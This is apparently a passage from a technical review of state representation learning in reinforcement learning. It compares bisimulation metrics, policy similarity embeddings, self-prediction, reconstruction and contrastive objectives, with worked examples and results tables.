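An exact fit may need as many dimensions as there are states. The paper shows that 8 ln(N)/ε² dimensions are enough for a fit within a relative error ε, where N is the number of behaviourally distinct states. With a million such states and ε = 0.5, that is about 440 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, as in DBC, the guarantee covers only about 500 such states, even at the loosest tolerance. The theorem also does not show that training will find the right encoder. Agents trained with the kernel version performed about as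 well as those trained with MICo.

The paper also bounds the difference in values by adding a correction for random rewards to the reduced distance. As printed, the correction is too small. In the counterexample above, it is 0.45, which makes the bound 1.74, but the values differ by 1.82. Adding half of each state's self-distance instead gives a correct bound, which follows directly from the definition of the reduced distance. In the counterexample, this adds 0.53 and gives exactly 1.82.

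### SimSR and RAP

Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, treat MICo's non-zero self-distances as a defect. They keep MICo's recursion but scale every latent state to length 1 and compare states by cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so each state is at distance zero from itself. The basic version takes next observations from the replay buffer, like MICo. The full version draws next latent states from a set of learned dynamics models, and usually did better in their tests.

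The SimSR paper states that SimSR has the same fixed point as MICo. That cannot be right if outcomes are random in a way that affects reward. In the example with A and B, the average target for the state paired with itself is 0.45, but its cosine distance to itself is always zero. The paper's proof shows that the recursion has a unique solution, but not that any set of unit vectors can produce it.

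Zang and colleagues also argue that SimSR avoids embedding collapse, because two states with the same embedding must have the same value. This argument assumes the encoder has already learned the correct distances for a good policy. If the agent has never found a reward, SimSR's loss allows the same collapse as DBC's.

On five control tasks with plain backgrounds and five seeds each, SimSR nevertheless beat every baseline by a large margin on three tasks and was competitive on the other two. It outperformed DBC and MICo on all five. On three tasks with natural video in the background, it also beat CURL, a contrastive method that outperformed the other behavioural-similarity methods.

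Normalization seems to account for much of this. The agent did not reach acceptable performance without it, which Zang and colleagues take as support for unit length and zero self-distance. However, their published pseudocode computes the distance as 1 minus a dot product, which is a cosine distance only for vectors of length 1. If the ablation used this code, removing normalization also meant that the formula no longer gave the cosine distance.

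Another test changed the reward instead of the background. An encoder trained on making a simulated figure walk was frozen, and new SAC policies were trained on top of it to stand or run. These policies did much better than SAC agents trained from scratch on images, and nearly as well as SimSR agents trained for the new task. Walking, standing and running depend on much the same information about the body, so the encoder had probably kept what the new tasks needed. A new reward based on something irrelevant to walking would be a harder test.

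Chen and Pan introduced RAP in 2022. In a 2025 comparison of RAP with DBC, MICo and SimSR, Luo and colleagues report that RAP measures the distance between latent states with an angle, as MICo does, but uses DBC's formula for Gaussian distributions to compare predicted next states. Its encoder also learns from self-prediction and reward prediction. RAP's main novelty is its reward term, which Liang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) as removing the effect of reward variance.

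DBC, MICo and SimSR all compare recorded rewards, so reward variance from the policy's random choices adds to their target distances. Suppose that in one state the policy is equally likely to choose an action with a reward of 1 or an action with a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.5 under any lighting, so the reward term for two images of this state should be zero. But two rewards recorded in this state differ half the time, which makes their average absolute difference 0.5.

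Liang and colleagues consider RAP still unstable under sparse rewards, so their metric replaces recorded rewards with random draws from a learned reward predictor. The draws differ even if the agent has never earned a reward, which keeps the target distances above zero and prevents the encoder from collapsing. With this change and a matching exploration bonus, their agent outperformed recent baselines on robot-arm and maze tasks. But before any reward arrives, equally noisy predictions push two images of the same room as far apart as images of two different rooms, so the randomness doesn't indicate which differences matter for the task.

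### Comparing actions instead of rewards

All these metrics treat states as similar when their rewards match. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can be the wrong criterion for transferring a policy to a new environment. Two situations may call for the same actions and pay differently, or pay the same and call for different actions. Their *policy similarity metric* compares the actions of the optimal policy π*:

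d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(d*)(P_π*(x), P_π*(y))

D measures how much the two action choices differ. With two possible actions and a deterministic policy, D is 0 if the choices agree and 1 if they do not.

Their main test is a simple video game in which a block moves right and must jump at a precise distance from an obstacle. Suppose the best actions from one state are "right, right, jump, right" and from another "right, right, right, jump", with the same actions afterwards. The actions differ at the third and fourth steps, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between the states is 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. Two states equally far from their obstacles have a distance of zero, wherever the obstacles stand. The on-policy bisimulation metric instead matched states equally far from the start of the level, even though the correct moment to jump may differ between them.

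Agarwal and colleagues prove that if an agent copies its action from the nearest known state under d*, its policy differs from the optimal one by at most a multiple of that distance. No such bound holds for bisimulation metrics. However, computing d* for a new environment requires that environment's optimal policy, so the agent has to rely on an encoder learned in training environments, which may not generalize to the new one.

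*Policy similarity embeddings* (PSEs) are the codes produced by an encoder trained with a contrastive objective. For each state in one training level, the nearest state in another level under d* is the match. Other states count as non-matching, with less weight if they are also close to the original state under d*. Because this objective matches observations by behaviour instead of appearance, PSEs are both behavioural-similarity codes and contrastive codes.

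The game has 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which make 286 levels. The agents learned by imitating optimal play on 18 levels and were then tested on the other 268. In the "wide" layout, the unseen levels mostly lie between training levels, while the "narrow" layout requires extrapolation. Some agents also trained with random convolutions, a form of data augmentation that randomly changes how an image looks. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

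| Training method | Wide | Narrow | Random layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolutions | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolutions + bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolutions + PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding a bisimulation loss made generalization worse in every layout, which is direct evidence against the idea that every behavioural-similarity representation helps an agent in new situations. The training method mattered as much as the metric. In the wide layout, agents solved only 17.5% of levels with the policy metric when the encoder matched distances directly, as in DBC, and 23.1% with the bisimulation metric and the contrastive objective.

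In a variant with coloured obstacles, the agent had to jump over red ones and hit green ones. Random convolutions hurt performance here because they taught the agent to ignore colour. PSEs did better because they keep colour information when the right action depends on it.

PSEs depend on good information about the optimal policy. In the jumping game, they still worked well when the metric used policies that chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time, but not when it used random policies. For harder control tasks, Agarwal and colleagues used policies that an agent had already learned. They trained on two background videos and tested on 30 others. PSEs raised the average score on each of the six tasks by 19 to 120 points out of 1,000, compared with an agent that started from the same learned policies and used only image augmentation.

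They also tried a linear control problem in which some observed features correlated with the best action during training, much like the daylight cue in the driving example. Merging states with nearly zero policy distance gave almost optimal results when these features changed, while three other methods failed badly. The agent trained in two environments where the misleading features differed. Matching states across them reveals which features can change without affecting the right action, which would not be possible with a single environment.

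### Learning the distance itself

The methods so far fix in advance how to measure distance between latent states. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, let the agent learn this as well. PAMD, or pairwise adaptive Mahalanobis distance, is

d(z, z′) = √( (z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′) )

G is a matrix that a small network computes for each pair of latent states. It weights some directions of difference more than others. In the worked example for DBC, the two latent states differ by (1.0, 0.5), a straight-line distance of 1.12. If G gives the first difference a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the distance is 0.92. With the weights reversed, it is 0.63. G can also weight combinations of these differences. PAMD scales G so that its diagonal weights sum to 1, because otherwise the network could satisfy the loss by inflating or shrinking all distances.

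Roh and colleagues used PAMD in a version of DBC with a deterministic dynamics model, because DBC's usual formula for Gaussian predictions assumes straight-line distances. The average scores over five seeds were as follows.

| Task | Training steps | Deterministic DBC | With PAMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 200,000 | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah run | 1 million | 350 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 150,000 | 630 | 860 |
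| Hopper hop | 2 million | 33 | 181 |

The original DBC with a probabilistic model scored 67 on hopper hop, so part of the largest relative gain comes from a weak baseline. PAMD scored 878 on cheetah run when it used the independent sampling of MICo and SimSR, compared with 778 for SimSR and 347 for MICo. Ordinary SimSR did much better than DBC with PAMD, so a more flexible distance helps but does not make up for the other differences between DBC and SimSR.

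Roh and colleagues then replaced the background of cheetah run with colour-shifted natural video. DBC with PAMD still clearly outperformed deterministic DBC, which lost more of its performance. They ran this test on only one task, where PAMD already had a large lead without the video.

The paper's most informative experiment tests whether a low distance loss means that the encoder has learned anything. It used experience recorded from a SimSR agent on a walking task to train two kinds of distance module: PAMD, and an unrestricted network that takes two latent states and outputs a number. Both had about 194,000 parameters. With the encoder frozen, the unrestricted network quickly reached a low loss, while PAMD's loss levelled off well above it. When the encoder could change too, both reached similarly low losses.

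The unrestricted network could therefore satisfy the recursion without improving the encoder, and structure that exists only in the distance module doesn't help the policy. In normal training on the same task, the agent with the unrestricted network performed much worse than the one with PAMD. The offline experiments with SimSR and MICo had already shown that the loss can be low even when the distances are wrong, but here it is low because the distance module learned the structure that the encoder should have learned.

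PAMD reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the latent states for noon and dusk differ along a direction that encodes lighting. PAMD can bring the distance between them close to zero by giving that direction almost no weight, and the loss then does little to make the encoder discard the lighting information. The policy still receives the full vectors, so its actions can depend on the lighting.

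## How do self-predictive representations relate to bisimulation?

DBC, MICo and PAMD train an encoder on pairs of situations by comparing the distance between their latent states with a target. Self-prediction instead trains a network to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and the encoder learns to produce latent states whose successors the network can predict. Combined with reward prediction, this produces representations closely related to bisimulation, although it needs no pairs and never measures how far apart two situations are.

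### Two predictions that prevent bad merges

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked out the link. A DeepMDP is a model of the environment that runs entirely on latent states. It consists of an encoder φ and two learned predictors, R̄ for the reward and P̄ for the next latent state, and each predictor has its own loss:

- reward prediction: |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|
- self-prediction: W( φP(s, a), P̄(φ(s), a) )

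Here φP(s, a) is the distribution of latent states that follow action a in state s, and W is again the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose both losses are zero for every state and action, and the encoder gives states s and t the same latent state. The predictors then make the same predictions for s and t, and these are correct for both. So for every action, s and t give the same reward and have the same chance of leading to each latent state. These are the two conditions of bisimulation, with states grouped by latent state. The encoder therefore merges only bisimilar states.

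In the five-room example, suppose an encoder gave the red room the same latent state as the locked room, which looks almost identical. "Right" leads from the red room to the hall and from the locked room back to itself, so self-prediction can be exact only if the hall also has that latent state. "Right" leads from the hall to the charging room, so the charging room must share it as well. But the charging room gives a reward of 1 and the locked room gives 0, so reward prediction fails. To predict both latent states and rewards exactly, the encoder must therefore give the red and locked rooms different latent states, even though the reward is several steps away.

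The converse does not hold. An encoder that gives all five rooms different latent states also has zero loss, because knowing the paint colour doesn't make anything harder to predict. The two losses rule out merging the red room with the locked room, but they don't require merging the red room with the blue one, as the exact bisimulation metric does by putting them at distance zero. An encoder can therefore bring both DeepMDP losses to zero and still encode every distractor in the image.

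Trained networks always make some errors, so Gelada and colleagues also bound how different two merged states can be. They scale the bisimulation metric so that its largest value is 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R and ε_P be the largest errors in reward prediction and self-prediction over all states and actions. If a change in the latent state never changes either prediction by more than its own size, the bound is

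d(s, t) ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2( ε_R + γ ε_P / (1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.01, two states with the same latent state are at most 0.2 apart. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari agents, the bound rises to 2. No two states can be that far apart, so the bound guarantees nothing. It also depends on the largest error anywhere, whereas training reduces the average error on the states the agent visits. Gelada and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for average errors.

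The DeepMDP experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In one, an agent saw a ring-shaped track as a 32-by-32-pixel image and earned reward for running clockwise around it. The DeepMDP encoder recovered the agent's position. An autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from a short vector, produced less meaningful distances between representations even when it reconstructed the images almost perfectly. In another version, the agent started on one of four identical tracks at random and could not leave it. The DeepMDP encoder discarded almost all information about which track the agent was on. The losses permit this merging but don't require it, so the simpler representation probably resulted from the network's limited size and the way it learns.

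Adding the two losses to an agent called C51 improved its scores on nearly all of the 60 Atari games tested, with three seeds per game. Self-prediction also worked better than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next one. These agents avoided computing Wasserstein distances by treating transitions as deterministic and comparing one predicted latent state with one actual latent state.

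### Predicting five steps ahead

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced self-predictive representations (SPR), a method that drops reward prediction and predicts further ahead. SPR adds one loss to Rainbow, an agent that learns *Q-values*, the returns it expects from each action in each situation. An update goes as follows.

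1. The program draws a short sequence of observations and actions from the replay buffer. It shifts each image by a few pixels and slightly changes its colours, a form of data augmentation.
2. The encoder turns the first image into a latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from this one and the recorded action, then predicts the one after from its own prediction, and so on for five steps.
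3. A second copy of the encoder, the *target encoder*, turns the five later images into latent states. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's weights, and the loss does not adjust them directly. In the slow version, each update keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the current weights.
4. Small additional networks compress the predicted and actual latent states. The loss rewards a small angle between the two resulting vectors at each of the five steps.
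5. The program adds twice this loss to Rainbow's usual loss, and both adjust the encoder.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SPR on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience per game, or about two hours of play. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an expert human. SPR's median score was 0.415, a record in 2020, against 0.268 for the previous best method. The comparisons behind this result still help explain the method, though the score itself is now of historical interest. All the agents below used data augmentation.

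| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predicting only one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| No prediction over time | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Squared distance instead of angle | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Rainbow without the SPR loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |

Predicting several steps ahead clearly helped. One-step prediction beat plain Rainbow on the mean but not on the median, which Schwarzer and colleagues consider unreliable because a handful of games determine it. The slowly moving target mattered less than the method's description suggests. The record-setting agent used the encoder's current weights as the target, and a slow average of the weights was better only without augmentation, where the median was 0.307.

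Augmentation makes any claim about behavioural similarity harder to support. It trains the encoder to ignore small shifts and colour changes that the designers chose, whether or not those changes matter in the game. If an SPR agent copes well with a new colour scheme, the reason may be augmentation rather than self-prediction.

SPR has no reward predictor, but value learning can take its place. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove that an encoder with exact self-prediction and correct optimal Q-values also contains enough information to predict rewards. The reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

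reward = Q(z, a) − γ E[ best Q-value at z′ ]

In the charging room, the Q-value and the next state's best value are both 10, so with γ = 0.9 the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. For "right" in the hall, the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. At this ideal end point, SPR satisfies the same conditions as DeepMDP and merges only bisimilar states. The proof requires correct Q-values for every action in every state, which an agent doesn't have while it is still learning.

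Ni and colleagues use these conditions to sort earlier methods. DBC combines value learning, reward prediction, self-prediction and a metric loss. MICo has value learning and a metric loss but neither prediction loss, and Ni and colleagues list its representation type as unknown. DBC is therefore much closer to DeepMDP than one would expect from its metric loss. Self-prediction accounts for much of the metric methods' benefit in tests with distracting backgrounds.

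### Why the latent states don't all become the same

An encoder that gives every observation the same latent state is useless, yet its self-prediction loss is zero because the next latent state is perfectly predictable. Reward prediction rules this encoder out as a final solution, but training can still get stuck near it. In the ring-track experiment, the DeepMDP encoder's output stayed close to constant for a long time before the reward loss changed it. Gelada and colleagues warn that escaping is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari. If the agent has never found a reward, the reward loss doesn't help, because always predicting zero is correct.

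Most later methods avoid this collapse with a *stopped gradient*: they treat the actual next latent state as a fixed target and adjust the encoder only through the prediction. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why this works in a simplified setting.

For example, suppose a robot switches between two rooms with probability 0.9 at each step, and the encoder represents the rooms by the numbers 1 and −1. The best prediction of the next number is −0.8 times the current one, with an average squared error of 0.36. Halving both numbers would reduce the error to 0.09, and setting them to zero would eliminate it. If the gradient passes through the target, training can lower the loss by shrinking the numbers. With a stopped gradient, the targets stay at 1 and −1 during the update, so halving the encoder's numbers would halve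 the predictions and raise the error from 0.36 to 0.52.

The proof generalizes this to a table Φ with one row per state and one column per number in the latent state. Tang and colleagues assume that the predictor is always the best linear one for the current table. The errors of a best linear fit are uncorrelated with its inputs, so they have no component along the existing columns. The encoder's update is built from these errors, so it can rotate the columns but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them. ΦᵀΦ therefore stays constant, and columns that start out different can never become the same.

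In simulations of 100 random environments, the columns started to align either when the gradient passed through the target or when noise made the predictor less than optimal. The theorem covers linear encoders, a fixed policy and infinitely small updates. With updates of a realistic size, Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse, although the encoder still captured information about the transitions.

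Ni and colleagues extended the proof to predictors that take actions into account and to slowly moving targets, then tested it on neural networks. On four simulated robots with latent states of 50 numbers, letting the gradient through the target left far fewer independent directions in the latent states and lowered returns. On 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards, the slowly moving target preserved the independent directions, but a stopped gradient on a target using the current weights lost some. The Atari results also show that a stopped gradient is not sufficient by itself. Removing the stopped gradient from SPR lowered the median score to 0.278, but measuring squared distance instead of angles lowered the score to 0.040.

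When rewards are missing, DBC's distance loss pulls all latent states together, but self-prediction with a stopped gradient doesn't, at least in the linear theory.

### What prediction keeps

A representation that avoids collapse may still not be useful for the task. Tang and colleagues also analysed which features self-prediction favours. They assumed that a transition from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, and that the columns of the representation matrix are perpendicular and equal in length when training starts. Under these conditions, learning moves towards the features that best predict their own next values, although it can stop before reaching the best set.

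Suppose a camera shows a lamp and a door. At each step, the lamp switches on or off with probability 0.01, and the door opens or closes with probability 0.1. If 1 and −1 stand for each object's two states, the expected next value is 0.98 times the current value for the lamp and 0.8 times for the door. These multipliers are *eigenvalues* of the transition matrix, and Tang and colleagues' objective adds up their squares. The lamp contributes 0.96 and the door 0.64. If the latent state has room for only one of them, self-prediction favours the lamp, even if only the door affects reward. If the lamp were instead equally likely to be on or off at every step, whatever its previous state, its eigenvalue would be 0 and self-prediction would favour the door.

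Self-prediction therefore filters out unpredictable distractors but not predictable ones. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) prove that in the worst case, where the distractor has enough features with larger eigenvalues than those of the task, the features that self-prediction favours retain only the average of the reward. Slowly drifting clouds would be a natural example of such a distractor.

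Adding reward prediction or value learning changes which features help reduce the loss. An encoder that dropped the door in favour of the lamp would have a large reward error. The extra loss does not penalize keeping the lamp, so an encoder with room for both can keep both. Reward prediction protects task information from being displaced by distractors, but whether the encoder drops the distractors depends on the size of the latent state, the loss weights and the course of training.

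### When self-prediction helps

Voelcker and colleagues used the same linear theory to compare self-prediction with reconstruction of the next observation. Reconstruction should give better features when it is the encoder's only training signal, because it preserves information that could matter for any reward. Self-prediction should work better when combined with value learning. They prove that some set of features allows an exact value function and is also left unchanged by training on the self-prediction loss, so the two losses need not conflict. Reconstruction favours particular features, and if these leave out part of what the reward depends on, training on the combined loss converges to an inexact value function.

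They tested these predictions on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 seeds per experiment. When added to value learning, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, reconstruction did much better, and self-prediction learned no relevant features in several games. Seaquest, which has the sparsest rewards of the five, was an exception. Reconstruction alone worked better there than reconstruction with value learning, and as well as self-prediction with value learning.

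Two experiments added distractors to the observations. When the distractor was random noise, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. In the other experiment, Voelcker and colleagues appended two running copies of the game Freeway, controlled by random actions. No method had a clear advantage, and in several games none of the agents learned at all. This fits the theory, since the screens of a running game are far more predictable than noise. The Freeway test is more realistic than the noise test, because moving backgrounds in the real world have structure.

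Ni and colleagues appended between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. As more were added, agents with self-prediction lost performance more slowly than agents that predicted the observations, although with 128 random numbers every method did badly on a four-legged robot called Ant. These were easy distractors because the random numbers were independent from one step to the next. On the 20 grid-world tasks, which had clean observations and rare rewards, self-prediction beat an agent without any auxiliary loss but did worse than predicting observations.

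The grid-world tests also compared two ways of adding reward information. Training the encoder on self-prediction and value learning worked markedly better than training it on self-prediction and reward prediction without letting the value loss update it. The two setups have similar theoretical justifications, so the difference lies in how easily they learn. When rewards are rare, a reward predictor has very little to learn from, while Q-values spread information about a reward to earlier steps.

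### Self-prediction in 2025 and 2026

Self-prediction is now a standard component of agents. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a state-of-the-art method from 2025 that combines self-prediction with predicting rewards and the end of an episode, which is essentially DeepMDP with one more prediction. The same paper reports that recent agents of this general type match or beat DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns a model of its environment and reconstructs images. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) applies the approach to a model that handles both images and text. Its agent predicts latent states and rewards over several imagined steps, with an extra loss to prevent collapse.

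The benefit still varies by task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found self-prediction crucial in some environments and harmful in others, with more variation than any other component of its agent. It suggests this is because self-prediction helps to retain information when rewards are uninformative.

Other work leaves out rewards so that one representation can serve many tasks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder on self-prediction and adds a loss that keeps its features diverse, because self-prediction alone made the latent states too similar. Without a reward, such an encoder cannot distinguish a distractor from something a later task will need.

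*Joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs) have the same difficulty. A JEPA predicts the latent representation of one part of its input from another part, such as a later video frame from an earlier one. When the prediction also depends on the agent's action, this is the same as self-prediction. *VJEPA* (2026) contrasts the approach with MuZero, a game-playing agent that also predicts latent states without reconstructing images but relies on learned values and policies.

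In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) describe how JEPAs favour "slow features" such as backgrounds and lighting, which are easy to predict because they barely change. This is the lamp problem in a modern model. They tested DINO-WM, which plans by predicting the outputs of a large pretrained image encoder. It navigated a simple maze poorly when the background changed, even though the maze worked as before. A larger image encoder would not necessarily help, since it also extracts information irrelevant to control.

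Their remedy adds a second encoder, trained with a distance loss like DBC's but without the reward term, so the model can still plan for tasks it has not seen. Toso and colleagues report that this made planning more robust to new backgrounds and distractors in the maze and in an object-pushing task, with latent states up to ten times smaller than DINO-WM's.

Bisimulation theory doesn't fully explain this success. Without a reward term, an exact solution would merge all states, just as DBC's loss allows when the agent never finds a reward. Toso and colleagues prevent this with a third loss, which forces the latent states to vary. They apply it to directions that the slow features don't dominate, after finding that the direction of greatest variation in the pretrained encoder's output mostly reflected background and layout. That choice helps determine which information the representation keeps,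 and it would discard needed information in a task where the layout, or anything else that changes slowly, matters.

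## What do pixel-reconstruction and contrastive objectives keep instead?

Reconstruction and contrastive objectives are the main alternatives to behavioural similarity, and both can train an encoder without any reward. With reconstruction, the encoder tends to keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, while with a contrastive objective it tends to keep whatever distinguishes matching observations from the rest. Neither objective is defined in terms of the task, so what the encoder keeps depends on how the images vary and which observations the designer chooses to match.

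### Redrawing every pixel

An *autoencoder* joins the encoder φ to a decoder D, a second network that turns the latent state back into an image. For an image o with n pixels, the usual loss is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ( oᵢ − D(φ(o))ᵢ )²

A pixel-reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. If a robot covers 5% of the image and all pixels vary equally from image to image, reducing the background error by 5.3% lowers the loss as much as reconstructing the robot perfectly. Under the same assumption, a 3-by-3-pixel ball in an 84-by-84 image accounts for only 0.13% of the loss, so an encoder with limited capacity can omit it with almost no increase in loss.

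Reconstruction wastes latent capacity on the background only when the background varies between training images, as with moving video or changing weather. The decoder can store a background that is identical in every image, such as a plain studio floor, in its own weights, so the latent state doesn't need to contain it.

The best-known agents trained this way belong to the Dreamer family. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a *world model* that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of latent states. Each latent state combines a memory h of earlier steps with a part z that adds information from the current image. The world model's loss is

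L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred measures how well h and z together predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn trains the model to predict z from h alone, and L_rep trains the encoder to make z easier to predict. The last two terms switch off once they fall below a small threshold, because otherwise the encoder could make z easy to predict by dropping information about the image.

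Dreamer already includes self-prediction and reward prediction. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), Dreamer's decoder also requires all information about the observations to pass through the latent state.

Pixel reconstruction gives the encoder thousands of numbers to learn from in every image, even if the agent has never found a reward. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, tested how much this matters on 55 Atari games. Preventing the image loss from training the latent states lowered scores on 51 games and raised them on 3. Doing the same with the reward loss lowered scores on 22 games and raised them on 15. The paper suggests that representations less tied to past rewards may generalize better to unseen situations. This could explain the 15 improvements, but the experiment did not change the games between training and testing.

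### Choosing the pairs

Most contrastive methods use the InfoNCE loss, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one observation with code q, a matching code k⁺ and several non-matching codes k⁻, it is

L = −ln [ exp s(q, k⁺) / ( exp s(q, k⁺) + Σ exp s(q, k⁻) ) ]

Here s is a similarity score, often based on the angle between two codes. Suppose q scores 2 with its match and 0 with each of three non-matching codes. The fraction is 7.39/10.39 = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If the encoder gave every observation the same code, all four scores would be equal, the fraction would be 1/4 and the loss would rise to 1.39. The non-matching codes therefore prevent the total collapse that can occur in DBC and self-prediction.

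Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) forms each matching pair from a recurrent network's summary of the observations so far and the encoding of an observation several steps later. *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022) explains that minimizing the CPC loss maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between present and future, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

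*CURL* (2020) applied contrastive learning to an agent without a world model and reported record data efficiency on tasks where world models and decoders had dominated. It treats two random crops of the same observation as a match and crops of other observations as non-matches, so its pairs don't involve time. The contrastive loss trains the encoder alongside the usual reinforcement learning losses.

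An encoder can lower the InfoNCE loss by keeping any information that an input shares with its match but not with the non-matches, so the same loss can produce very different representations.

| Matching pair | Non-matching observations | Favours keeping | Little reason to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops of one image (CURL) | Other images | Anything that identifies the image, including its background | Exact position in the frame |
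| Present and near future (CPC) | Other recordings | Anything that persists within a recording | Unpredictable changes |
| Present and near future | Other moments of the same recording | Predictable changes within a recording | Anything fixed throughout it |
| Behavioural matches in two levels (PSEs) | Other states | Whatever determines the right actions | The look of the level |

If a video plays behind the robot, CURL's two crops of an image show the same video frame and most other images show different ones, so the background is an excellent clue to which crops belong together. CURL's designers could remove this clue by changing the background between the two crops, but they would have to know in advance that backgrounds don't matter. Augmentation can also remove too much. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) warn in *R2-Dreamer* that random shifts can push small objects out of the image.

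### The slow-feature problem

Contrastive objectives that predict the future share the JEPAs' bias towards slow features. Sobal and colleagues (2022) gave the basic argument in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Suppose each recording has its own fixed pattern of random noise behind the moving objects. If the encoder copies nothing but part of that pattern, the latent state never changes within a recording, so the prediction error is zero.

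A variance penalty would not catch this failure. Sobal and colleagues used VICReg, a loss that adds two conditions to prediction. Each number in the latent state must vary across the batch, and different numbers must be uncorrelated. Latent states that copy the noise from different recordings meet both conditions. They also minimize InfoNCE, because they match perfectly within a recording and spread out evenly between recordings.

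*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this only shows that a useless encoder can reach zero loss, not that training favours one. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) fills much of that gap. It considers an ideally trained encoder whose latent state must carry a fixed amount of information, and proves that the encoder keeps the set of features whose present values reveal most about the same set's next values. A pattern that stays the same from one step to the next reveals its own next value completely, so if it is detailed enough, it can fill the latent state, leaving no room for other features.

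Sobal and colleagues tested the argument on a million short videos of a dot moving in a 28-by-28-pixel square. After training, they froze the networks and fitted a linear *probe*, a linear model that predicts the dot's position from the latent state. With noise that changed in every frame, reconstruction, VICReg and SimCLR (a contrastive method using InfoNCE) all worked well, although reconstruction needed retuning. With fixed noise, VICReg and SimCLR no longer captured the dot's position, even after extensive tuning, while reconstruction still worked when the noise was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

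In another test, the videos contained three dots: one moved according to known actions, one moved at random and one stayed still. The table gives the probe's error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
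| Direct training on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The probe had to follow the dots using only the first image and the actions, so even direct training could not reduce the error on the random dot below 0.180. VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network. SimCLR had the same error on both moving dots, close to 0.180, which suggests that it kept each dot's approximate starting position but made little use of the actions.

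Reconstruction came close to the best possible result for all three dots, including the random one, which Sobal and colleagues wanted the encoder to ignore. The extra information can help or hurt, depending on the later task. If the reward depended only on the controlled dot, an exact behavioural-similarity code would drop the still dot's position, but an agent that later had to steer the controlled dot to the still one would need it.

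The same failure occurs in current world models. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one, LeWorldModel, on a version of the game Pong. On a scale where 0 is a perfect reading and 1 is no better than guessing the average, the probe's error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score, but 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. With an untrained encoder, the ball's error was 0.143, so training had removed information that was there at the start. The latent state had 192 numbers, although describing the game takes only six, apart from speeds. Tuning brought the ball's error down to 0.163 in Pong but hardly helped in a more complex golf game.

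In a third game, where the agent controls a dinosaur that jumps over cacti, the encoder first captured the dinosaur's position and then lost it completely between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps. The training loss did not reflect this, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss it.

Karmann and colleagues' remedy adds a loss that trains the model to predict an encoding of the difference between two successive images from their latent states. They tested it on four control tasks with a wood-grain background that changed between attempts but not during them. LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 20.4% of attempts on average, against 81.8% with the new loss and 77.2% with inverse dynamics. In Pong, however, inverse dynamics kept only the bats, which the agent controls, and lost the ball.

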